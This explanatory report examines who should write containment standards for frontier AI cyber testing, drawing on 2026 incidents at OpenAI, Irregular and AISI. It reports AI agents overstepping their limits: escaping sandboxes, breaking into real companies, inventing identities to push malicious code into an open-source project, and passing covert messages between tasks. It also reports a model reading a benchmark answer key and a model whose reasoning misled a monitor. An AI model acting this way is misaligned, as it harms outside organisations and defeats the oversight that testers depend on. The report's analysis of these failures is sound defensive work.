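# Who should set containment standards for frontier AI model testing

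## What is containment in AI model testing, and what would a standard for it contain?

In AI model testing, containment means the technical and organisational measures that keep a model from affecting anything outside the test. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because developers and outside testers look for dangerous abilities in them before release. In the summer of 2026, containment failed at several organisations within weeks of each other. They had no common standard to follow, and who should write one depends a good deal on what it would have to cover.

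### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether it could do serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. For cyber tests, evaluators often use a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. They give an AI agent (a model with tools, such as a command line, that let it act over many steps) a goal, such as retrieving a file hidden on the network. The agent must explore the network, find a weakness, work its way further in and retrieve the file without human guidance.

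Testers repeat the exercise many times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran one such challenge 122 times across seven models in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post by Irregular, a private firm that tests models for developers, describes a more elaborate scenario in which the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, and take data from a production database without detection. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a release, with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, so someone has to carry out whatever a containment standard requires within that time.

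Testers remove a model's safeguards because they make the results harder to interpret. Commercial models have filters that block dangerous activity, and training that makes them refuse some requests. If a model with these safeguards fails to fetch the file, the tester can't tell whether it was unable or unwilling. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that such guardrails can hide a model's capabilities. They say evaluators get a better estimate from versions without refusals or filters. They want to avoid false negatives, in which a model has a dangerous ability that nobody detects.

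The tester removes the model's built-in protections while asking it to attack something, so the environment around the model has to provide nearly all the containment.

### Why a sandbox is not enough

A sandbox is the isolated computing environment in which a model under test acts. In AISI's design, the testing software runs outside the sandbox and sends in commands to carry out the model's actions. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code, host isolation keeps the model from breaking into the machine that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls its contact with other systems.

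A test can be tightly contained in one respect and open in another. In July 2026, AISI's agents did not break out of their sandbox, but some used the internet access AISI had deliberately given them to act against real people and organisations. Containment therefore has to include the decision to open a route out of the sandbox, and the people who monitor that route and can close it.

### The parts of a containment standard

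The closest thing to a first draft of a standard is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST (the US standards and measurement agency), the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST's part came from CAISI, its centre for AI testing and standards, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security agency, followed in November with *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). Together, the two documents cover most of what a standard would need, but they leave some large gaps.

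The largest gap is the lack of grading by hazard. A written quiz about network security doesn't need the same containment as an autonomous attack on a simulated company. Biosafety levels give laboratories four graded sets of precautions for biological agents, but the AI guidance has no comparable scale. The Australian publication sets something like a single threshold by focusing on tests where the agent has code execution, tools, credentials or networks, or where testers have reduced the safeguards. AISI wants stronger sandboxes for more capable models and higher-stakes tests, but leaves the choice to senior owners and technical leads, case by case. That may well produce good decisions, but outsiders have no standard to check them against. Charnock and colleagues propose a three-level scale, AL1 to AL3, but it grades how much access an outside evaluator has to a model, not how securely the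 model is contained.

Isolation is the more familiar part. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting communication between agents and using single-use infrastructure, so that one run leaves nothing behind for the next. They also tell builders to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. This is demanding because builders have to assume that the model will probably use even an ordinary setup mistake.

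Outbound access is any network route from the sandbox to systems outside it, including the internet. It can range from an air gap, which allows no connection, to the open internet. An allowlist falls in between, permitting a short list of destinations and blocking everything else. The US agencies favour a strict allowlist "where possible", with any traffic passing through a monitored gateway. This wording leaves whoever runs the test to decide whether a strict allowlist is possible, which is the hard part.

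The advice on credentials, meaning the passwords and keys an agent can use, is conventional. The agent should have only those its task needs, and they should be short-lived and easy to revoke.

Monitoring a cyber test is hard because the agent is supposed to attack things. Irregular reports that existing tools flag most of the legitimate activity, while real incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns in. Still, Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that missing monitoring was the common failure in the 2026 cases. The president of METR, a non-profit evaluator, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems for monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*), but the US agencies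 caution against relying on those systems alone. A standard could make monitoring easier by requiring an alert whenever the agent connects to an address that isn't on the allowlist, because that is wrong however it came about, while an attack inside the test range may be legitimate.

Stop conditions specify in advance what ends a test and who may restart it. The US agencies want a written policy that sets responses to defined scenarios and is enforced automatically, and the Australian agency wants operators to test the emergency shutdown. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its July alert, which is quick for a human team, though an agent can do a lot in that time. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made first,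 which were tighter internet controls, monitoring during the run, and redesigned tests.

Incident notification needs a definition of an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. AISI had not specifically told its agents to keep away from real people, but their behaviour would still seem to count because the definition covers implicit policies. The definition excludes actions that an adversary induced, for instance by planting instructions for the agent to read. The agencies want organisations to tell affected parties, the government and the public, but they list severity scores among the areas for future work.

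The last element of a standard is proof that the controls work. The US agencies recommend attacking the controls before relying on them, and working with independent external auditors. Irregular adds that testers should recheck an evaluation before every run, because the internet around it changes. Irregular's own public account shows how little a reader can verify without agreed evidence. Woodward, an outside critic, complained to The Record that the account gave no dates, no named owners for the fixes and no criteria for checking them: "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." A standard could specify the evidence required, such as a log showing that someone tried the forbidden route before the test and found it blocked.

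### Realism against safety

Each of these restrictions can make a test less informative. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success shows the system can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't set an upper limit on what it can do. If an agent without internet access fails to retrieve the file, it may lack the skill, or it may only lack a tool that any real attacker would have downloaded in a minute. In the second case, the developer may release the model believing it is weaker than it is.

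Irregular argues for controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and threat scenarios "lose fidelity" without it. But *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) cites security experts who say that models with the most powerful cyber abilities may need fully cordoned-off environments. OpenAI's agents had already got past ordinary network restrictions.

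The conflict is probably narrower than it looks. AISI gave agents open internet access partly so that they could download tools, but testers can often load the tools beforehand or allow access only to the sites that host them. AISI also says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. A closed test can't easily reproduce open-ended research, such as looking up a flaw published yesterday. Neither AISI's incident report nor Irregular's post gives a figure for how far scores fall without the open internet, though such a figure would settle much of the argument.

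After its incident AISI decided that internet access must be "actively justified rather than a default". Turned into a rule for everyone, this might read: *no outbound internet access in cyber tests with safeguards off, unless a named person approves it.*

This example rule bans nothing outright and makes one person answerable, but its drafter must still decide whether a single allowlisted download site counts as internet access, whether safeguards are "off" if the tester disables one filter out of several, and whether the named person works for the developer or the testing firm. With thousands of simulations in three days, that person could feasibly approve each test design but not each run. The rule also covers only deliberate connections. It would have applied to AISI, which chose to connect its agents, but not to tests connected by accident, because nobody knew there was anything to approve.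 To cover those cases, the rule needs a check that the route is actually closed.

### Four jobs and four kinds of text

"Setting standards" combines four jobs: writing a rule, adopting it, checking compliance and punishing breaches. For the example rule, someone drafts the sentence and defines its terms. A developer or testing firm adds it to its procedures. An auditor asks to see the approvals and tests the network. If the approvals don't exist, someone imposes a fine or a client cancels a contract.

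One body need not do all four, and a body that writes good standards may be bad at enforcing them. Three agencies wrote the October practices, for example, but companies decide whether to adopt them, the agencies suggest that outside auditors do the checking, and there is no penalty for a breach. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known non-profits and private research organisations for checking.

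The text can also take different forms, which bind developers to different degrees.

| Form | Who issues it | What follows if a developer ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance | Anyone, including agencies and companies | Nothing directly, perhaps embarrassment after an incident |
| Formal standard | A recognised standards organisation, under its published procedure | Nothing, unless a contract or a law requires it |
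| Certification | An outside body that has checked the developer against a standard | The developer gets no certificate, or loses it |
| Law | A legislature, or a regulator acting under its powers | Fines, orders or prosecution |

Conformity assessment means checking that an organisation meets a standard, whether the organisation checks itself or an outsider does. Certification is one kind of conformity assessment. Accreditation is official confirmation that the checker is competent.

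Best practices can develop into formal standards, and official texts also draw on them. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it does not want to mandate requirements but hopes to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, explains the word only through phrases such as "best practice" and "the state of the art". Whoever defines best practice therefore determines much of what the access rule requires.

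### The candidates and how to compare them

Four kinds of organisation could write a containment standard. AI companies and private testing firms, such as OpenAI and Irregular, could each write down the rules they work by. An industry consortium such as the Frontier Model Forum could agree on rules for its members. National AI institutes and cyber security agencies could turn the guidance they already publish into a firmer standard. Formal standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), could develop one through their committees.

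Speed is the time from a known need to a published rule, and then from publication to revision. The first public disclosure of a failure that the rule addresses is a reasonable fixed starting point. Counting from OpenAI's disclosure in late July 2026, the US practices took about twelve weeks and the Australian guidance about sixteen. The time to revision may matter more. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

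Conflict of interest here means what a standard's author would gain from a weak rule or from a strict one. A weak rule would let a developer test more cheaply and release earlier. Researchers cited by Morris in *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* say that the methods for securing test environments are largely understood, but that cost and competition discourage their use. A large developer can also gain from a strict rule that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. That would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. A testing firm might profit from selling compliance services. Governments can have a conflict too, since AISI would have to follow any rule it wrote for testers.

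The relevant expertise comes from building such environments and attacking them. General security experience helps, but Irregular's trouble with monitoring tools suggests that it doesn't fully transfer. AISI has experience in both building and attacking. It built a sandboxing toolkit, helped CAISI, METR and the evaluator Apollo Research adopt parts of it, and tests whether agents can escape. But its own evaluation went wrong in July, even though it had already published guidelines on sandboxing.

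## What went wrong in the tests of 2026?

Between January and July 2026, AI agents in cyber tests broke into real companies' systems or acted against real people. OpenAI, Irregular and AISI ran the environments, and all the tests used models with reduced safeguards. The causes differed: OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment, Irregular's machines were online by mistake, and AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet without saying what they could do there. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm that compared three of the disclosures in August, warned that conflating them "will lead to the wrong remediation". Conflating them could also lead to the wrong standard, since a rule that prevents one of these failures may not prevent another.

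### OpenAI's agents broke out

OpenAI was testing its own models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit flaws in software. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software from a package server inside OpenAI's network. That server could reach the internet, and containment failed there.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, when the models were still in training. An internal team saw some of this access that month, but the leaders who handled the later security incident didn't know the agents were leaving each other messages on the server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. A week later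 the agents' traffic took the server down. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. It restarted its cyber tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

Some of them were stuck on their tasks and looked for answers elsewhere. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. They also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and into an account on another service. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. Its staff made the connection the next day, and the company announced it on 21 July. Lowenstein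 Sandler, writing before OpenAI's full account came out, put the time to identification at "days", but it was nearly eight weeks counting from 26 May.

A containment standard could have helped in two ways. It could have treated any shared service that reaches the internet as a route to the internet, so that the package server got the same scrutiny as a direct connection. It could also have required a test to stop at the first unapproved outside contact and not resume until someone had found the cause.

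Ordinary security practice already covers much of what went wrong that summer. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* lists limited privileges, divided networks, outbound restrictions and continuous monitoring among the recognised controls relevant to those failures. The agents did use previously unknown flaws, but security teams layer their defences because nobody can patch such flaws in advance. Ordinary practice is less help with the decision of 27 June, when the people on call had to judge how much attacking was too much in a test that called for attacks.

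### Irregular's test machines were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search and stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and by 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) traces all three to Irregular's environments. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online and neither company knew. Anthropic attributes this to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular.

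According to Anthropic's first account, the company harmed most had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked it in four separate runs, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In September Anthropic added that the model had deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to gain further access. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. When Anthropic published its first account, it had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

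In its review, Anthropic used an AI agent to search the transcripts, the records of what each model did, but the agent missed a set of runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting material for an outside investigation by METR. The runs included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. This was the oldest known breach, and it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as severe.

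Three other developers had used the same supplier, and Irregular told them about the breaches in late July. OpenAI (2026) published an account within a week. Meta confirmed a case without releasing a full report. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal broke the story.

| Developer | When it happened | When the public learned | Harm outside the test | Account |
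| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | January, and from April | 30 July; September for the January case | Models entered three organisations' systems, and others in January | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Not stated | 4 August | A model broke into one website; no known effect beyond that site's data | OpenAI |
| Meta | Not stated | Early August | A model broke into one unnamed company; Meta has not confirmed a press report that it altered systems there | ComplexDiscovery |
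| Google | May | 18 September | Gemini entered three companies' systems and stopped on finding that they were real | Sabin |

Irregular describes all of this as one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario.

In these cases, the relevant part of a standard is proof that the controls work. Before the test, someone tries the forbidden connection, and if the connection succeeds, the test doesn't start. This check is routine network engineering, and Anthropic lists it among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, along with monitoring logs in real time and reading transcripts more thoroughly.

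The name clashes were avoidable too. Fictional targets in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google tests all shared a name with something real. Testers could have used endings such as ".test", which internet naming rules have long reserved and which never lead to a public website. Those endings would make an exercise look less realistic, so a tester might reasonably prefer to check that an invented name isn't already in use.

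Each run in Anthropic's four incidents took between 10 and 34 hours, so monitoring would have had time to work. When Anthropic later tried its new tools on these cases, the monitors that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. The monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. An alert on unlisted addresses wouldn't have depended on what the model wrote.

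### AISI connected its agents on purpose

AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced its own. The agents were supposed to stay inside a simulated network. The prompt named the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, according to OpenAI, but it gave no rules for using the open internet. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions online.

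In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI itself detected the activity on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Containment took about an hour, but the agents' activity had by then gone on for up to three days.

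AISI's rate of one run in twelve isn't really comparable with Anthropic's original, far lower rate of six in 141,006, because Anthropic has not said how many of its runs had a live connection, while AISI openly gave its agents one. AISI's rate is still high for one model, Mythos 5. A single run with GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for two of the actions, so the other nine runs must have come from the 43 with Mythos 5, a rate of about one in five.

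A standard would deal with this when somebody decides on outbound access. It could require an approval, an allowlist and a written statement of what the agent may do online. Security firms hired to attack a client's systems already work under rules of engagement that set out what they may touch. AISI had done about half of this. But AISI also says that open internet access with the developers' filters off had been "common practice in frontier AI evaluations", so a tester who followed that custom would have made the same choice.

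Another cause, common to all three operators, was that agents often had no legitimate way to finish their tasks. In some AISI runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. During the OpenAI incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among the 198 of 898 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. Two of Anthropic's models looked elsewhere when they couldn't reach the simulated target, and the one in the January case broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

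Ordinary security practice offers little guidance here, because a human tester who gets stuck can call the client. A standard could require testers to check that every task can be solved by the intended route. But testers looking for the limit of a model's ability need some tasks that may be impossible, so it is probably more practical to require that the agent always have a way to give up. That wouldn't prevent every violation, since some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

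### The Kimi K3 test

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stayed within its sandbox's limits in a test that often appears in the same list. Frontier Security, a US testing firm, ran the model on a benchmark built with AISI's software. The sandbox blocked most of the web but allowed a few sites for software maintenance. One of these was GitHub, where programmers share code and where the benchmark's answer key was also available. The model fetched the key and read the answers.

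ComplexDiscovery classes this as a failure of benchmark integrity and outbound control rather than containment, because the model used a route the testers had left open. The score was still not a valid measure of the model's skill.

The case also suggests that access to GitHub should count as internet access, even if it is the only permitted download site. AISI's agents made their most serious attempt on GitHub too, so an allowlist that included the whole site would not have prevented either problem. The list has to specify which files a test needs, and allow downloads but not uploads.

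### Was it only misconfiguration?

A sceptic could read this record as a series of mistakes that competent people avoid. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, blames human error for the Google case. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that one badly configured environment shows a problem with managing a supplier, and doesn't tell us what models can do in the way that four developers losing control of four models would. If that is right, the remedy is to check the connection and hire suppliers who check it, and a new standard would mostly create paperwork for people who already know what to do.

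The objection is largely right about Irregular's environments. Testing whether a machine is online doesn't require a committee, and Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The objection is much weaker for the other two operators, because OpenAI's agents got through the isolation it had put in place, and AISI's internet connection was working as intended.

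Even in Irregular's case, telling people to be diligent assumes they had agreed on what diligence meant, and apparently they hadn't. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how these "typically internet-enabled" evaluations should run. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the tests as offline by design, and Irregular similarly said in a blog post quoted by CyberScoop that it had made internet access available "unintentionally". But if such tests usually had a connection, an engineer who found one might not have thought anything was wrong.

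In a post of 4 August, after a supplier's test had broken into a real website, OpenAI said that it would review how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope, assesses requests for internet access, and sets expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. A containment standard would cover much the same subjects, so the post suggests that much was still unsettled. ComplexDiscovery calls the relevant controls recognised practices, but finds no settled legal standard of care for AI evaluations. The contracts that might have set out who was responsible for what are not public.

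No one was required to test the connection. Anthropic and Irregular could each have done so, but neither caught the problem for months. The search began only because OpenAI had disclosed an unrelated failure. Four large developers and a specialist supplier all missed the same simple fault, so asking companies to try harder is a weak remedy.

This reply has limits, because a written rule wouldn't have closed the connection by itself, and a firm that skips a check can also record it as done. The Irregular cases are good evidence for a short rule requiring that the customer receive proof of compliance before the run, but much weaker evidence for a long document.

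In July, Anthropic leaned towards the view that these were mainly operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were simulated. By September it had revised that view, concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and calling their behaviour reckless. In a replica of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing to about 30% of the time. The research model that had stopped on its own may have done so by chance, since it carried on attacking in most reruns. The open connection was still a mistake, but testers can't rely on a model to notice such a mistake and stop.

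Google cited the model's behaviour as its reason for not disclosing. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately". Kerns connects this statement to reports that Gemini took no information from the companies. Gemini had still broken into three of them. Google contacted those companies but told other developers and testers nothing until September. A notification rule could avoid this argument by applying whenever an agent enters an outsider's system, however well it behaves afterwards.

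### What the failures mean for the choice of author

A developer, a private testing firm and a government institute all ran tests that went wrong, so none of them can cite a clean record as a reason to let it write the rules. Formal standards organisations have had no such failures, but they don't run such tests. The failures shouldn't disqualify anyone from setting standards. OpenAI and AISI have each published a detailed account of their mistakes, and anyone drafting a standard would learn more from those accounts than from most general security advice.

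A containment standard has to cover suppliers such as Irregular as well as developers, and its author needs some standing with both. Even if each developer had written excellent rules for tests on its own machines, those rules could have missed the supplier's environment. Each developer could search only its own transcripts, and only Irregular could see that its customers shared a problem. Irregular learned of the problem from Anthropic on 27 July and told OpenAI two days later.

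Somebody also has to pass warnings between organisations that compete or have no contract with each other. In July, warnings came mostly through public announcements, which were slow. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and announced this publicly on 30 July, and AISI started its open-internet test between those dates.

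## Can AI companies and private testing firms set the rules themselves?

OpenAI published at least five texts on containment in the four months after it announced the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. Irregular, the supplier whose test machines were online by mistake, announced a white paper on the same subject in August, but by early December there was still no sign of it. The main reason to let both companies write the rules is that they know test environments first-hand, but they would also have to pay to comply with strict rules.

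### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which dates from May, applies to models the company has released, and to internal use only in some cases where a model might evade oversight. A model being tested in the company's own research cluster could easily fall outside it.

On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review "in the coming weeks" how it handles outside tests of its models. A developer's terms for such tests could apply widely, because it decides who gets a version of its model with the filters off and can set the same conditions for a private firm and a government institute. But AISI's July test used models from two developers. If each developer had its own terms, AISI would have to meet both sets in one environment.

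Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold with no end date. Smaller runs and evaluations continued, so Fortune's (2026) description of a pause in "some aspects" of training is about right. OpenAI paused training partly because of the breach and partly because it had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

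Under the rules in the same post, code that a model writes has to run in a stronger sandbox, and one compromised workload or support service must not be enough to open a route to the internet. The network rule addresses the July failure, in which the agents got out through a single package server. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as an immediate halt, which is stricter than what OpenAI wrote. The rule is still a real change from June, when the people on call let a flagged test continue because they judged that it didn't need to stop. Under the August rule, they would have to establish that the alarm was false.

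On 28 September, 69 days after its disclosure, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, and other safety-critical industries already use them. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, the training team has to answer a dissent written by someone else, who looks for flaws in the argument. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically, so a stop no longer depends on the people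 on call. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

*OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026) reports that containment failed again on 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network configuration. Late that month, OpenAI stopped training for 11 days.

The strictest rule came on 23 October, after 94 days. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI's frontier models will no longer have internet access during training. Instead, as 程 explains, they search and browse a large stored collection of web pages. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI says it also strengthened containment for internal evaluations and had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the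 internet, and ways to pass messages between isolated tasks.

A single company does not look especially fast from these dates. OpenAI took 94 days to announce an end to live internet access in its own training, while three US agencies published practices for everyone in about twelve weeks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI because it had to build an offline environment before it could describe one, while the agencies only had to give advice. OpenAI also published its first substantial rules after 28 days, well before the agencies published their practices.

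### Anthropic, Meta and Google

By May, Anthropic had published an engineering post reporting that Claude models had "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task. The company warned that as models improve, they make fewer mistakes but find more surprising ways to reach a goal, many of which get past "restrictions nobody thought to write down". That warning describes the hazard as well as any short statement a government has published since. Yet Anthropic didn't find out that Irregular's machines were online until it searched its own records in July, so a developer can understand the hazard well and still miss it at a supplier.

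*Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of its model's activity after the breach in Irregular's environment, and that Meta said the model had changed a website's database. Constantin counts seven weeks between the first of the four developers' announcements and the last, which was Google's. Each company decided for itself when to announce, and a good notification rule at one would have had no effect on the other three.

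### Irregular's white paper

Irregular's paper is the main example of a private vendor trying to write guidance for the whole field. According to OpenAI's post of 4 August, the paper would share best practices for containment and for running cyber evaluations securely, and OpenAI would take part. Later that month Irregular promised an "open whitepaper". EconoTimes found on 3 November that the paper still had no publication date. One small firm writing about its own work should be the quickest route to guidance, but more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure it had apparently produced nothing that a tester could follow. OpenAI appears to be the only contributor to have come forward publicly.

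Its contents have to be guessed from the lessons in Irregular's August post. Irregular wants a written agreement with its customers on each test's setup and assumptions. Besides the recheck before every run, it wants log monitoring designed for evaluations and a framework, agreed in advance, for sharing transcripts after an incident. It is also setting up an internal team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. The written agreement is probably the most useful of these, because Anthropic attributed its incidents to a misunderstanding between the two companies. But the post does not specify who must test the connection or whether a failed test stops the run.

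Outside experts were harsher. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, points out that Irregular gives three different explanations for the clash between its fictional company name and a real domain: human error, the domain not being widely known, and new domains continually appearing. Rechecking names before each run helps most with a domain that appeared after the firm designed the test, but Irregular doesn't say in its post whether this one did. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said the monitoring difficulties seemed like something "you would have solved before offering your testing services".

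In October 2024 Irregular published a three-part series on best practices for designing evaluations, and in 2025 it reported that its test system had found three previously unknown flaws in real software, all since patched. A lack of competence is therefore unlikely to explain the delay. A paper that settles who should have checked the connection would also help establish who was at fault in the spring, and Irregular and its customers may find it hard to agree on that.

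### What companies can do that others can't

OpenAI's October exercise is the best argument for letting developers write the rules. A standard has to hold against the next model, which only the developer has in the months before release, unless it chooses to share it. An outside body that tested its draft standard against released models might approve a boundary that the next generation would get through. OpenAI also disclosed that its own agents had beaten its defences, which a company that only wanted to look good could have left out.

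Developers also know the routes a model could use to get out of their test systems. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and it removed shared services that might be vulnerable. An outsider working from a checklist could easily have missed that a server for installing software also provided a route to the internet.

Companies can also revise their own rules quickly. Between August and October, OpenAI went from isolating its higher-risk work to taking frontier training offline, and it didn't need anyone else's agreement. But a company can relax a rule just as quickly, and if the rule appeared only in a blog post, the company has no obligation to tell anyone about the change.

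Rules based on one company's systems also tend to suit that company. OpenAI could afford to store a large part of the web for its models to browse, but a testing firm with a few dozen staff probably couldn't. If a stored web became the standard, the small firm would have to rent one from a developer or stop running tests that involve browsing.

### Who pays for a strict rule

OpenAI says its new controls brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. eWeek reports this as a fifth of a computing cluster, but the share is at most about a sixth, since 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of monitored work make 120 in total. It is lower if some work goes unmonitored. A sixth is still a lot, and eWeek reports that OpenAI told The Register it won't pass the cost directly on to customers,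 which gives OpenAI an ongoing reason to look for savings.

Competition makes this problem worse. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a later company post in which OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI has an interest in saying so because it wants rivals to accept the same limits, but the reasoning is sound.

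The conflict is clearest where a text leaves room for judgement. In August, OpenAI put its largest run on hold to gather "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaves as intended, but did not say what result would be enough. OpenAI loses money while the run is on hold, and it also decides when to resume. The September vetoes help a little because a single reviewer can stop a run, but all the listed reviewers work for OpenAI.

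Developers have a less obvious conflict of interest over outside tests. A developer could cite a strict containment rule to justify refusing access to a tester whose findings might embarrass it. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the possibility is a reason not to let developers alone set the terms for independent tests of their models.

The problem for a testing firm is that it depends on its customers. ComplexDiscovery lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as clients of Irregular, and Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026) adds Google. Irregular has 50 employees and announced an $80 million funding round last year. It also works for governments, so it doesn't depend entirely on these four companies, but losing even one would presumably hurt.

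Irregular's August account suggests how this can affect what a firm publishes. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but readers could not have learned from the post that a fourth developer was involved. That developer, Google, had a breach from the same issue and had known since late July, but did not comment publicly until 18 September. Irregular may have had contractual reasons for its silence, but it was the only organisation that could see the whole problem, and for weeks it let its customers decide what the public knew.

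The same pressure could shape a rule about how much time testing firms get. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, cited time pressure when he explained the setup error in November. A standard might reasonably require more than the two or three days the firm usually gets. Irregular knows better than most whether two or three days is enough, but a firm would take a commercial risk by telling its customers to delay their releases.

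Irregular also sells an evaluation platform that several leading developers already use. If its white paper required monitoring tools built specially for evaluation logs, the requirement might be right, but Irregular would still be one of the few firms ready to meet it. Someone who doesn't sell such a platform should check a requirement like that before it goes into a standard.

### Do incidents cost companies enough?

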